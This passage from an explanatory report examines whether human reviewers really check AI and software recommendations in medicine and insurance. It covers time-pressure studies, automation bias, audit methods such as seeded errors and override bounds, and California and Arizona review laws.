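None of the differences in overall accuracy was statistically significant. The results are consistent with students who had 15 seconds scoring anywhere from 2 points lower to 19 points higher than those with unlimited time. With only seven people in each group, one weak student can lower the average a lot, and the slowest student in the unlimited group was also the least accurate.

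Fifteen seconds may have been enough for these images, in which case more time would not have improved accuracy in any of the three groups. The students with more time may also have convinced themselves that they saw fractures that weren't there. Radiologists in the Edwards study also raised fewer false alarms under pressure. If hurry makes reviewers less inclined to object, they will make fewer unnecessary objections but may also miss more real errors, which a single accuracy score can hide.

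Studies this small are common in the field. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, published in Radiology Business, reports that a review by Muroff and Berlin found that many articles were based on a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

### Half a second with a mammogram

The best evidence that a short review can still be informative comes from experiments in which experts see an image only briefly. *The Gist of the Abnormal* (Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues, 2013) reports that radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones better than chance after a quarter of a second, while people without training could not. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that the radiologists' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.7 at that speed and rose to about 1 when they had two seconds.

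Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tried to find out what the radiologists were detecting. They showed each image for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances, then covered it with a white outline of the breast and asked the radiologists to rate it from 0 (certainly recall the woman) to 100 (certainly normal).

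Radiologists viewing a single breast reached a d′ of 1.16, equivalent to 72 percent correct if half the images show cancer. They still beat chance when they viewed the woman's other breast, which had no visible cancer, with a d′ of about 0.6, or 62 percent. Removing fine detail from the images made them much less accurate, while removing coarse structure had little effect. The researchers think experts learn to recognize a texture that runs through the tissue. When asked to locate the cancer, the radiologists did no better than chance.

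Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, collect figures that show how much a proper look adds:

| | d′ after a glimpse | d′ with free viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 1.14 (half a second) | 1.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 1.0 (a fifth of a second) | 2.5 |

If half the images are abnormal, radiologists judge about 72 percent of mammograms correctly after a brief look and 83 percent when they can view them freely. For chest X-rays, the figures are 69 and 89 percent. Much of their skill is therefore available almost at once. Raat and colleagues let 11 radiologists look at mammograms for as long as they liked but told them to report a first impression without searching. They did no better than 16 others who had half a second. The two groups were small and took part a year apart, but the result suggests that the extra accuracy in free viewing comes from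 searching the image, and that looking longer without searching adds little.

A glimpse is far too unreliable for a diagnosis, because so few women in screening have cancer. At the rate Norwegian screening detects it, 63 of every 10,000 women would have cancer. With a d′ of 1.16, radiologists would have to recall about 3,700 healthy women to catch 50 of those 63 cancers. If they recalled only 3 percent of healthy women, they would catch about 15. These are rough figures from the standard model behind d′, but no screening program could accept either result.

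Radiologists' first impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each for half a second. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the minimum standard for reliability, and agreement between radiologists was poor.

German radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 32 times as long as these half-second glimpses, so there is no reason to assume those scans got no real review. But the finding about glimpses doesn't carry over to an insurance file or a debt case. A radiologist can take in a whole image at once, while a reader has to go through text in order, at about two words per half second. The decision in a file also tends to depend on one fact, such as a date or an earlier diagnosis. After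 a glimpse, radiologists couldn't say where on the image the cancer was, and a doctor who refuses treatment because a file "looks wrong" likewise has no specific reason to give in the letter.

### Time pressure when AI gives advice

A reviewer can always save time by accepting a recommendation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether time pressure makes people do this more often. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images of tissue. The percentage matters because a common DNA test is reliable only if at least 25 percent of the cells in the sample are tumor cells.

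The experts judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an estimate from AI software. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the expert's first judgment was on the correct side of the 25 percent line, the software's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert's second judgment was also on the wrong side.

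| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts accepted wrong advice in 7 percent of cases with or without the countdown, but they ended up further from the correct answer under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made this bias more severe but not more frequent.

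The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is weak. The experiment had too few cases to rule out that the countdown raised the rate by as much as four percentage points. The difference in severity is based on 19 cases in each column, and the errors varied so much that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. The 7 percent is also hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the software was right, so when the software was wrong, the experts must have given in to it more than 7 percent of the time. But some of them would have crossed the 25 percent line on a second attempt without any software.

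The experts relied on the software more when they were in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same 28 people, reports that they moved 48 percent of the way from their own estimate to the software's without the countdown and 54 percent with it. If an expert's estimate was 20 percent and the software's was 40, the countdown would raise the final answer from 29.6 to 30.8 percent. This effect is statistically significant but small. More experienced experts relied less on the software. Because the participants are the same, the 2026 results don't independently confirm the 2024 ones.

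*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer effect on how often people accepted bad advice. The participants were ordinary people online who prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens by working through a list of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. *Overreliance* was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a person followed.

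In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien, though nothing happened if they ran over. The score gave half credit for the second-best medicine.

| | Seconds per case | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timer | 86 | 0.66 | |
| No AI, timer | 44 | 0.51 | |
| Advice shown first, no timer | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown first, timer | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |

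Time pressure raised overreliance from 41 to 59 percent. Because 40 percent of the recommendations were suboptimal, people followed about seven more suboptimal recommendations per 100 cases. Yet their score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without AI. Under time pressure, people did much better with AI advice than without it, even though the advice was often wrong.

People with advice and a timer earned about 65 points an hour, compared with 36 without the timer, but they also lost about 23 points an hour to bad answers, up from 11. A puzzle game player would accept that exchange, but a patient who is wrongly refused gains nothing when the company decides more cases correctly.

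An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, did not find a significant rise in overreliance. Each person alternated between five minutes with a timer and five without. Once people had worked with the timer, they kept working fast without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Reviewers may likewise keep working fast after a company relaxes its time targets.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people accept wrong advice more often, and the speed–accuracy curve may explain why. Pathologists normally estimate tumor cells at a glance, and the countdown hardly hurt their accuracy when they worked alone. In Swaroop's study, checking an alien's rules takes about a minute, so people who had to hurry skipped part of the check. A doctor who has to compare a recommendation with a long file is closer to the position of Swaroop's participants, although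 they were not professionals and had only a small bonus at stake.

### Making people judge before they see the advice

One possible remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of *cognitive forcing* in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). It reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations, but people tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them less. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy mental effort.

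Swaroop and colleagues also had people answer before seeing the advice, but got a weaker result. Without a timer, people followed 36 percent of the poor recommendations when they answered first and 41 percent when they saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. With a timer, the figures were 44 and 59 percent, a significant difference. The score barely changed, at 0.76 and 0.74. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the puzzles may have been so unfamiliar that people without a timer were already thinking carefully.

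Answering before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per case under the timer, 14 seconds longer than seeing the advice first. Over 100 cases, that adds 23 minutes and prevents people from following about six poor recommendations, at roughly four minutes each. Four minutes is little time to spend preventing a mistake that means a refused operation, but a lot for one that means a disputed eye test.

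A company could save time by having people answer before they see the AI's advice only where this helps most. People who relied heavily on the AI early in the session usually did so later too. On hard puzzles under the timer, they scored about 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they answered first. People who relied on it less gained nothing from answering first and took longer. The researchers looked for this pattern after the experiment, so it needs to be tested in a new one. Experts who have already worked out an answer may also ignore good advice.

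An enforced delay, such as a button that stays gray for 30 seconds, is simpler than asking reviewers for their own answer first. It can help people who would otherwise click out of habit, but it doesn't require them to do anything while they wait. Asking for an answer first produces a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the software's output, although a reviewer in a hurry can enter anything.

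### Why fast reviews look accurate in the logs

A company with millions of logged reviews might try to skip the experiments and check whether its quick decisions were wrong more often. This usually gives a misleading answer, because easy cases are both quicker and more often correct. Suppose a doctor decides 1,000 cases:

| Type of case | Time spent | Cases | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 seconds | 800 | 8 (1%) |
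| Hard, in a hurry | 40 seconds | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Hard, unhurried | 120 seconds | 150 | 30 (20%) |

Hurrying doubles the error rate on hard cases. But if the log doesn't record difficulty, a manager could wrongly conclude that the doctor should speed up, because the log shows 28 errors in 850 reviews of under a minute (3 percent) and 30 errors in 150 longer reviews (20 percent).

Comparing the error rates of fast and slow decisions can mislead even when all the cases are equally hard. *Fast and slow errors* explains that, in a common model of decision-making, telling people to hurry makes them less accurate, but at any one level of hurry, a person's fast answers are as accurate as their slow ones. A log from a single month with a single time target might therefore show no relation between speed and errors, even though a lower target would cause many more errors.

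Comparing fast reviewers with slow ones can also mislead, because a skilled doctor may be both quicker and more accurate than a colleague but would still make more mistakes if forced to go faster. For this reason, *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* warns against using either speed or accuracy alone to measure ability.

Matching cases by type helps somewhat. AuntMinnieEurope reports on a study that compared scans whose reports contained errors with control scans. The 27 CT scans with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, and the controls took 25.0. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant, but CT times varied so widely that the study could have failed to detect radiologists spending eight minutes less on the scans with errors. If those scans were also harder, a careful radiologist should have spent longer on them, so similar times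 could be a sign of hurry.

Workload figures can mislead in the opposite direction. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read 46.6 scans on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. A longer list gives more chances for an error, as with a pharmacist's busy shift. If half of all shifts have 20 scans, half have 50, and every scan has the same 1 percent risk of an error, the shifts with an error will average about 41 scans and the others 33. The same study found that shifts on which a radiologist overlooked something averaged 49.5 scans, while those on which a radiologist saw it but misread it averaged 43.3. A longer list doesn't explain this gap as easily, because both groups of shifts contain an error, and we would expect someone in a hurry to overlook things.

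The reliable solution is to randomize how much time each case gets. An insurer could double the usual allowance for some cases, which is easier to defend than cutting it, and have other doctors check the decisions without knowing which cases got more time. It should compare all the cases given the longer allowance with all the others, even if some doctors didn't use the extra time. Counting only the cases where they did would distort the result again, because those are the hard ones. If extra time reduced wrong decisions from 15 to 10 percent, about 680 cases in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At Cigna's handle times, a single doctor decides that many prior authorizations in little more than a week.

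## Measuring how closely a reviewer engaged with a case

To find out what a reviewer did with a particular file, an auditor needs a record of how the reviewer used it, or a test whose answers the auditor already knows. Giving randomly chosen cases more time shows only whether the extra minutes improve an office's decisions.

### What a log can record besides time

A log can list the documents that the reviewer opened. If refusals depend on whether the patient has tried physiotherapy, and the doctor opened the treatment history in only 140 of 500 cases, the doctor checked it during the review in at most 28 percent of them. The doctor may have read it earlier or relied on a nurse's summary, so the auditor has to look for evidence of both. A record that the doctor opened a document is much weaker evidence than a record that they didn't, because opening it takes one click and some software loads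 the whole file at once.

The log can also be used to check whether review time rises with the length of the file. At four words a second, reading 1,000 more relevant words should take about 250 seconds longer. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on both a 300-word file and a 3,000-word file isn't reading all of the long one, though a reviewer who knows which page has the deciding information may not need to. Long files also tend to be difficult, so reviewers may spend the extra time thinking more than reading.

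Wise and Kuhfeld (2019) report in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?* that students guess more often on test questions with more to read. Reviewers may likewise give up on the longest files first, so those files are worth examining separately.

To compare review time with difficulty, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the reviewer, such as how often other doctors disagree about similar cases. Uneven review times can be a good sign. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's weak points, though this doesn't prove that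 they caught more errors.

A written reason is evidence that the reviewer read the file if it cites a correct fact from the file that the software's output didn't contain. "The scan of 3 March shows no pressure on the nerve" could meet this standard, but "criteria not met" doesn't because it cites no such fact. If software drafts the reason, even a detailed one isn't evidence that the reviewer read the file.

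Test psychologists also need to judge how closely people engaged with a task. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a method that classes a student's written answer as "perfunctory" if the student spent less than 10 percent of the average time on it or less than 10 seconds, whichever limit is lower. An auditor can also count how many of a reviewer's written reasons recur word for word. Some repetition is legitimate, because the same rule applies to many patients.

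### Blind second reviews and eye tracking

In a blind re-review, a second professional decides the case without seeing the first decision or the software's recommendation. Hiding the recommendation matters because two reviewers who both follow the software will agree. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, that reviewers who see the machine's verdict before forming a view are no longer independent of the machine.

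Careful experts sometimes disagree, so the auditor needs two blind reviewers to get a baseline. Suppose the two agree with each other on 88 percent of files. If they agree with the signed decisions on 87 percent, the original reviewers probably did about as well as anyone would, but if they agree with those decisions on only 70 percent, something went wrong.

High agreement with the blind reviewers doesn't prove that the original reviewers read anything, because they could also have reached it by signing good software's recommendations unread. Files where both blind reviewers reject the recommendation are more informative. If the original reviewers usually accepted the recommendation in those files, their sign-off added little.

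Eye tracking records where on the screen a person looked and for how long, so it can reveal changes that decision times don't show. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching X-ray images of baggage look at fewer objects when weapons are rare, and decide faster that there is nothing to find. But people can look straight at something and miss it. The British mammogram readers who missed more cancers with AI looked around at almost the same rate with it as without it. Eye tracking is also intrusive and expensive, so it suits small studies with volunteers better than routine audits.

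### How test psychologists detect rapid guesses

Psychologists have studied for nearly three decades how to recognize students who click through a computer test without trying. They call an answer a *rapid guess* if the student gave it too quickly to have understood the question. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, reports that such answers are a sign of disengagement whether or not the test matters to the student.

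Wise and Kuhfeld found that students' accuracy fell sharply when they answered a question in less than the minimum time it needs. Among these rapid guesses, better students were generally no more likely to be right than weaker ones. Students who guessed also preferred the middle options, so they were right about a third of the time when the answer was B and a seventh of the time when it was D. The content of the question therefore had little influence on these answers.

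Researchers set the time threshold in several ways:

| Method | Threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 3 or 5 seconds for every question | Ignores the length of the question |
| Share of the average | 10 percent of the average time, up to 10 seconds | Misses slower guesses |
| Accuracy | The time at which answers become more accurate than chance | Requires known right answers |
| Two groups | The dip between a cluster of fast answers and a cluster of slow ones | Requires two separate clusters |

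*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used a five-second cutoff for every question and excluded students who answered more than 10 percent of the questions faster than that. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* used 10 percent of the average time as its cutoff for guessing because real attempts are rarely that fast.

Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019), in *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, recommend checking any response-time threshold for rapid guessing against several criteria. Answers given faster than the threshold should be right about as often as pure guesses, the researcher should inspect the distribution of response times, and the threshold should not exceed 10 seconds. They add that small changes to the threshold make little difference to further analyses.

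That is reassuring about averages, but individual answers are harder to classify. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods of identifying rapid guesses with a separate measure of how fast each person could make a simple choice. The methods misclassified 8.0 to 9.6 percent of answers by Finnish speakers and 8.7 to 16.4 percent of answers by everyone else. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, say this benchmark probably detected only completely thoughtless guesses and missed people who glanced at a question and then gave up.

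In a simulation of 4,680 conditions, the two-group method was the most robust when some people were guessing. The accuracy method sometimes set a threshold even when nobody was guessing. The researchers recommend using both kinds of method. Even so, error rates like these are too high to justify disciplining a reviewer over one fast case.

### Adapting the thresholds to professional files

Often only one reviewer sees a file, whereas thousands of students answer the same question, so the auditor has to set thresholds by type of case and length of file. The reading minimum is a natural starting point. The 10-second cap is too low for files because an average reader gets through only 40 words in that time. Basing the threshold on the office's own average also fails if most reviews are rushed. If the average is 1.2 seconds, a threshold of 10 percent of the average is 0.12 seconds, which would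 flag almost no reviews because hardly anyone can click that fast.

The accuracy check needs a larger change to work for reviewers. A student who guesses on a four-option question is right about a quarter of the time, but a reviewer who accepts every recommendation without reading the case is right as often as the software, which may be 95 percent of the time. Accuracy may therefore barely drop when reviewers stop reading cases.

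The difference between reading a case and accepting the recommendation unread appears when the software is wrong, because accepting it unread then always gives the wrong answer. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* describes a similar adjustment, in which researchers can set the chance level at zero for questions that students are unlikely to guess correctly. An auditor who knows which recommendations were wrong could look for the review time below which reviewers catch almost none of them.

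Often nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification*, propose a method that can work without right answers. It tries many possible thresholds, splits the answers into fast and slow at each, and calculates how much this split reveals about which answers people gave:

> information = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that remains once we know whether it was fast or slow

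The method measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and chooses the time threshold that gives the most information about whether reviewers disagree with the software. Suppose they disagree in 3 of 300 cases they decide in under 10 seconds, 30 of 300 that take 10 to 60 seconds, and 40 of 400 that take longer. Splitting the cases at 10 seconds gives 0.024 bits of information and splitting them at 60 seconds gives 0.005, so the method chooses 10 seconds.

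The researchers tested the method on mathematics answers from Finnish students in the international PISA tests, not on professional decisions. In a log of reviews, the threshold might only separate easy cases from hard ones, because reviewers decide easy cases quickly and have little reason to disagree about them. The researchers warn that the method can detect some other difference between fast and slow answers.

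### The override bound

An auditor who knows the software's error rate can calculate the largest share of errors that reviewers could have caught. Catching an error means rejecting or changing the recommendation, so reviewers can't have caught more errors than they made overrides. In *N* cases, there are *N* × override rate overrides and *N* × error rate errors. Dividing the first by the second gives:

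> share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers override it in 1 percent, they catch at most 20 percent of its errors. In 1,000 cases, that means 50 errors and ten overrides, so at least 40 errors get through. If only six of the ten overrides are correct, they catch 12 percent of the errors.

Ralph Gulko, the debt collection lawyer, rejected 10 of 673 complaints. Nobody knows the real error rate, but if, for example, 5 percent of the 673 had been wrong, he could have caught at most 30 percent of the errors.

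The bound makes Wagner's criterion, that a nominal reviewer hardly ever changes a decision, less ambiguous. But the error rate must be estimated without relying on the reviewers' own overrides, most obviously by blindly re-reviewing a random sample. If the re-review finds 20 errors in 400 cases, the true error rate is probably between 3.1 and 7.6 percent. If reviewers override 1 percent of decisions, the bound could be anywhere from 13 to 32 percent.

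Ghanem takes the stricter view that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This is reasonable over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen. If the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, a batch of 50 cases has about a 60 percent chance of containing no errors, and even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override.

A high override rate alone does not prove careful review. Under the bound, a reviewer who overrides 5 percent of cases at random could have caught every error, but will actually catch about 5 percent of them. The bound is even less informative about doctors who override 95 percent of drug alerts. Some catches may also be missing from the log. If a reviewer phones the clinic about a wrong code and the clinic resubmits the request, the auditor should count that as an override.

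### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a case that an auditor puts in the queue with a recommendation known to be wrong, to see whether the reviewer catches it. In a study, Biro and colleagues did this with draft replies to patients, and an employer could do it in ordinary work. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer catches.

Suppose a reviewer catches none of 40 seeded errors. If the true catch rate is *c*, the probability of this result is (1 − *c*)⁴⁰. That probability falls to 5 percent when *c* is 7.2 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher. Dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors is a quick approximation, which here gives 7.5 percent.

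| Caught out of 40 | Plausible catch rate (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | at most 7% |
| 10 | 13–41% |
| 20 | 34–66% |
| 30 | 59–87% |
| 40 | at least 93% |

Forty seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost none, but too few to distinguish one who catches 50 percent from one who catches 60 percent. If seeded errors make up 2 percent of the queue, a reviewer has to decide 2,000 cases to encounter 40. At Cigna's handle time of four minutes per case, that takes about 133 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work.

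The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. A planted error may be easier to notice than the software's own errors, which often look plausible. Ghanem suggests measuring this with a ratio:

> ratio = share of the software's own errors missed ÷ share of seeded errors missed

If a reviewer misses 30 percent of the seeded errors but 60 percent of the software's own, the audit reports only half the reviewer's real miss rate. The best seeds are therefore real mistakes found through appeals or blind re-reviews, used in roughly the proportions in which they occur. They should include missing facts and overlooked exceptions as well as wrong names and dates.

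The auditor can also vary how deep in the file the evidence lies. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model on drafts that contained one wrong figure, such as another company's number or two swapped digits. The model caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. With human reviewers, an auditor could plant some errors that contradict the summary page and others that contradict only the surgeon's letter on page 40. A reviewer who catches the first kind but never the second is probably reading only the summary.

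The audit also needs similar cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested volunteers on simulated screening tasks. In one version, the volunteers knew that extra images with known targets had been added, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the first experiment, they searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra images. In a second experiment with more realistic images, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Seeding many errors can therefore make reviewers slower and more suspicious without making them better at telling correct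 recommendations from incorrect ones.

Errors planted to test reviewers must not harm real people. The safest test cases are closed cases with changed names and dates, kept in a copy of the system that can't send letters, release payments or order drugs. A planted drug order in a live patient record would be dangerous because a nurse might act on it. If the auditor changes the recommendation on an open case, somebody else has to decide the case again from scratch before anything goes out. The audit also takes pharmacists' time away from real patients, so a hospital shouldn't run it when they are already behind.

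### Fake weapons at airport security

For many years, airports have mixed fake threats into the ordinary work of screeners, the officers who check X-ray images of bags. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray machine's software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the software immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image, which delays the passenger by a few seconds at most. If not, other officers inspect the bag.

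In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in about 2.9 percent of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners whose catch rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test, which is good evidence that fakes measure a real skill.

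Airport screeners caught 79 percent of the smuggled items but a larger share of the fake ones, so their detection rate for fakes doesn't show how often they catch real items. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found that about a third of the fake images at one airport looked unrealistic. Seeded errors in insurance files could also look unrealistic, for instance if an invented patient's records are inconsistent.

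The airport data also show how many tests it takes to compare individual screeners. Psychologists call a score *reliable* if it ranks people consistently, and they rate reliability from 0 to 1. Screeners needed about 100 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. With 40 fakes, the standard formula gives only 0.48. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, which took 159 to 324 fakes depending on the half-year. The number of fakes needed rose over time as nearly everyone began to score well, so the airport needed harder images.

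A testing program can also fail because nobody collects the results. In 2016 the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that some American airports had not submitted required image projection data, which measure screeners' ability to identify prohibited items, between 2009 and 2014. GAO attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. The agency in charge of airport security had also found the pass rates from one of its covert testing programs unreliable.

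### Hiding or changing the recommendation at random

The most direct test of whether a reviewer's decisions follow the software or the facts is to change one while keeping the other the same. An auditor takes closed cases in which experts agree on the right answer, and randomly shows each with a correct or an incorrect recommendation. Two invented reviewers might refuse these shares of the cases:

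| Facts support | Software recommends | Reviewer A refuses | Reviewer B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | 3% | 2% |
| Approval | Refusal | 11% | 80% |
| Refusal | Approval | 86% | 12% |
| Refusal | Refusal | 95% | 96% |

A decides based on the facts of the case, while B mostly follows the software's recommendation. Changing the recommendation moves A's refusal rate by 8 or 9 percentage points and B's by about 80. Changing the facts moves A's by more than 80 points and B's by 10 to 16.

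A and B would be hard to tell apart in ordinary work. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and half of all requests deserve approval, A is right in about 96 percent of cases and B in 93 percent. B is slightly more accurate than A when the software is right.

Hiding the recommendation on a random half of live cases is gentler than planting wrong recommendations, because nobody sees advice that the auditor knows is wrong. Suppose reviewers agree with the software in 82 percent of cases when its recommendation is hidden and 97 percent when they can see it. The recommendation then changes about 15 percent of decisions. That may be an improvement if the software finds evidence that reviewers overlook, so a blind panel still has to check which decisions were right.

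This version needs many cases because software errors are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, the auditor needs about 97 errors in each half, or nearly 2,000 cases per half at a 5 percent error rate.

People may also work differently if they expect to see the recommendation later. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomized trial in which a bank gave its credit committees a computer-generated score for loan applicants. Some committees learned the score only after evaluating the application. They handled almost as many additional difficult applications as committees that saw the score first, although they had no new information during the evaluation. The researchers suggest that expecting the score gave people a reason to use what they already knew. A later version, *The Incentive Effect of Scores*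 (2015), also reports that scores made lending more profitable.

These results suggest that showing reviewers the software's answer after they decide could increase their effort without influencing the decision. They also complicate the audit, because a reviewer who expects to see the answer later may work harder than one with no software. Comparing hidden and visible recommendations therefore doesn't show what would happen if the company removed the software.

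### Gaming, surveillance and cost

Reviewers can satisfy most of these measures without reading more. If the employer requires at least 60 seconds per case, a reviewer can leave the file open and do something else, though a spike of decisions at 61 seconds would reveal this. Reviewers can also click through five required documents in four seconds, or paste a reason instead of writing one. They can meet a quota for overrides with trivial changes, such as approving 13 days of care where the software recommended 14. The auditor should therefore count only overrides that a blind reviewer considers justified.

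Engagement is harder to fake when errors are seeded into cases, because the reviewer has to find them. But colleagues can warn each other about the errors, and reviewers may learn to recognize the invented patients. The employer can also cheat by planting obvious errors or discarding bad results. An outside auditor should choose the errors and receive every result directly.

Recording every click or eye movement also puts staff under constant surveillance. A good doctor may become afraid to decide an easy case in five seconds, and so spend time on it that a harder case needs. Planting errors in the recommendations requires less monitoring, because the auditor only has to record whether the reviewer objected. The employer should still tell staff that it plants errors, and should report results for the whole office unless it has enough data to judge individuals fairly.

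The methods differ widely in how much time they take. Reviewing 40 seeded errors at four minutes each takes a reviewer two hours and 40 minutes, plus the work of preparing them. Having two doctors each blindly re-review 400 files at 20 minutes per file takes 267 hours. For an insurer that makes 100,000 decisions a year, that re-review adds less than ten seconds per decision.

*Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for when checking every case saves time overall. If a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking every case saves time when the error rate exceeds 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5 percent. An insurer that counts only its own losses will set this threshold too high, because the patient bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal.

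### What an auditor could request

A useful audit needs at least the following:

1. For each case, the recommendation, the decision, the review time, the documents opened, and whether the reviewer signed it alone or in a batch.
2. The length of the documents that the decision depends on, and who else had read them.
3. The software's error rate, from a blind re-review of a random sample of at least several hundred cases.
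4. The override rate for the same types of cases, split by approvals and refusals.
5. The catch rate on at least 40 seeded errors, with the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly rejected.

The raw counts matter more than the percentages, because the auditor needs them to calculate the uncertainty. No single result is enough to judge the reviews, but some combinations are fairly clear:

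| Results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Key documents unopened, few overrides despite frequent software errors, low catch rate | The reviewer is signing without checking |
| Key documents unopened, high catch rate | The reviewer knows the facts from elsewhere, or the seeded errors are too easy |
| Short times, high catch rate on realistic errors | The reviewer is skilled or the cases are simple, so a minimum time would be wasteful |
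| Few overrides, high catch rate | The software is probably right nearly all the time |
| Many overrides, low catch rate | The reviewer is objecting to the wrong cases |
| Long times, key documents opened, low catch rate | The reviewer is leaving files open, trusting the software too much, or missing knowledge or facts |

If review times are long but reviewers catch few errors, the auditor should hide the recommendation on some of the seeded cases before anyone asks for longer reviews. Reviewers who get these cases right without the recommendation have the knowledge and facts they need, and the recommendation is misleading them. If reviewers still get the cases wrong, the auditor should give the same files to a specialist. If the specialist can't find the error either, the file is probably missing documents needed to find it.

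## Legal tests of real review, and limits on workload

An auditor can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but few laws require anyone to do so. Most laws on algorithmic decisions require the review to meet a standard, such as being "individual" or "meaningful". Lawmakers could also set a maximum number of cases per day or a minimum number of minutes per case. Such limits are rare in this field, and the best evidence on how they work comes from two medical tests, the cervical smear and the colonoscopy.

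### Who may refuse treatment in California and Arizona

In September 2024, California enacted SB 1120, which regulates how health insurers use AI and other software to decide what they will pay for, in reviews before, during and after treatment. According to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), only a licensed physician or healthcare professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Existing law, as summarized in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), already described this person as "competent to evaluate specific clinical issues". The new law also requires the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

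SB 1120 sets no minimum review time. California sets deadlines for insurers, normally five business days for a request made before treatment, but these give reviewers a reason to hurry.

The list of what the reviewer must consider may matter more than a minimum review time would. A doctor who looked only at the codes, the policy and the basic claim information, as Cigna's lawyers described, would have trouble showing that they had considered the patient's medical history, even if the review took five minutes.

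Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

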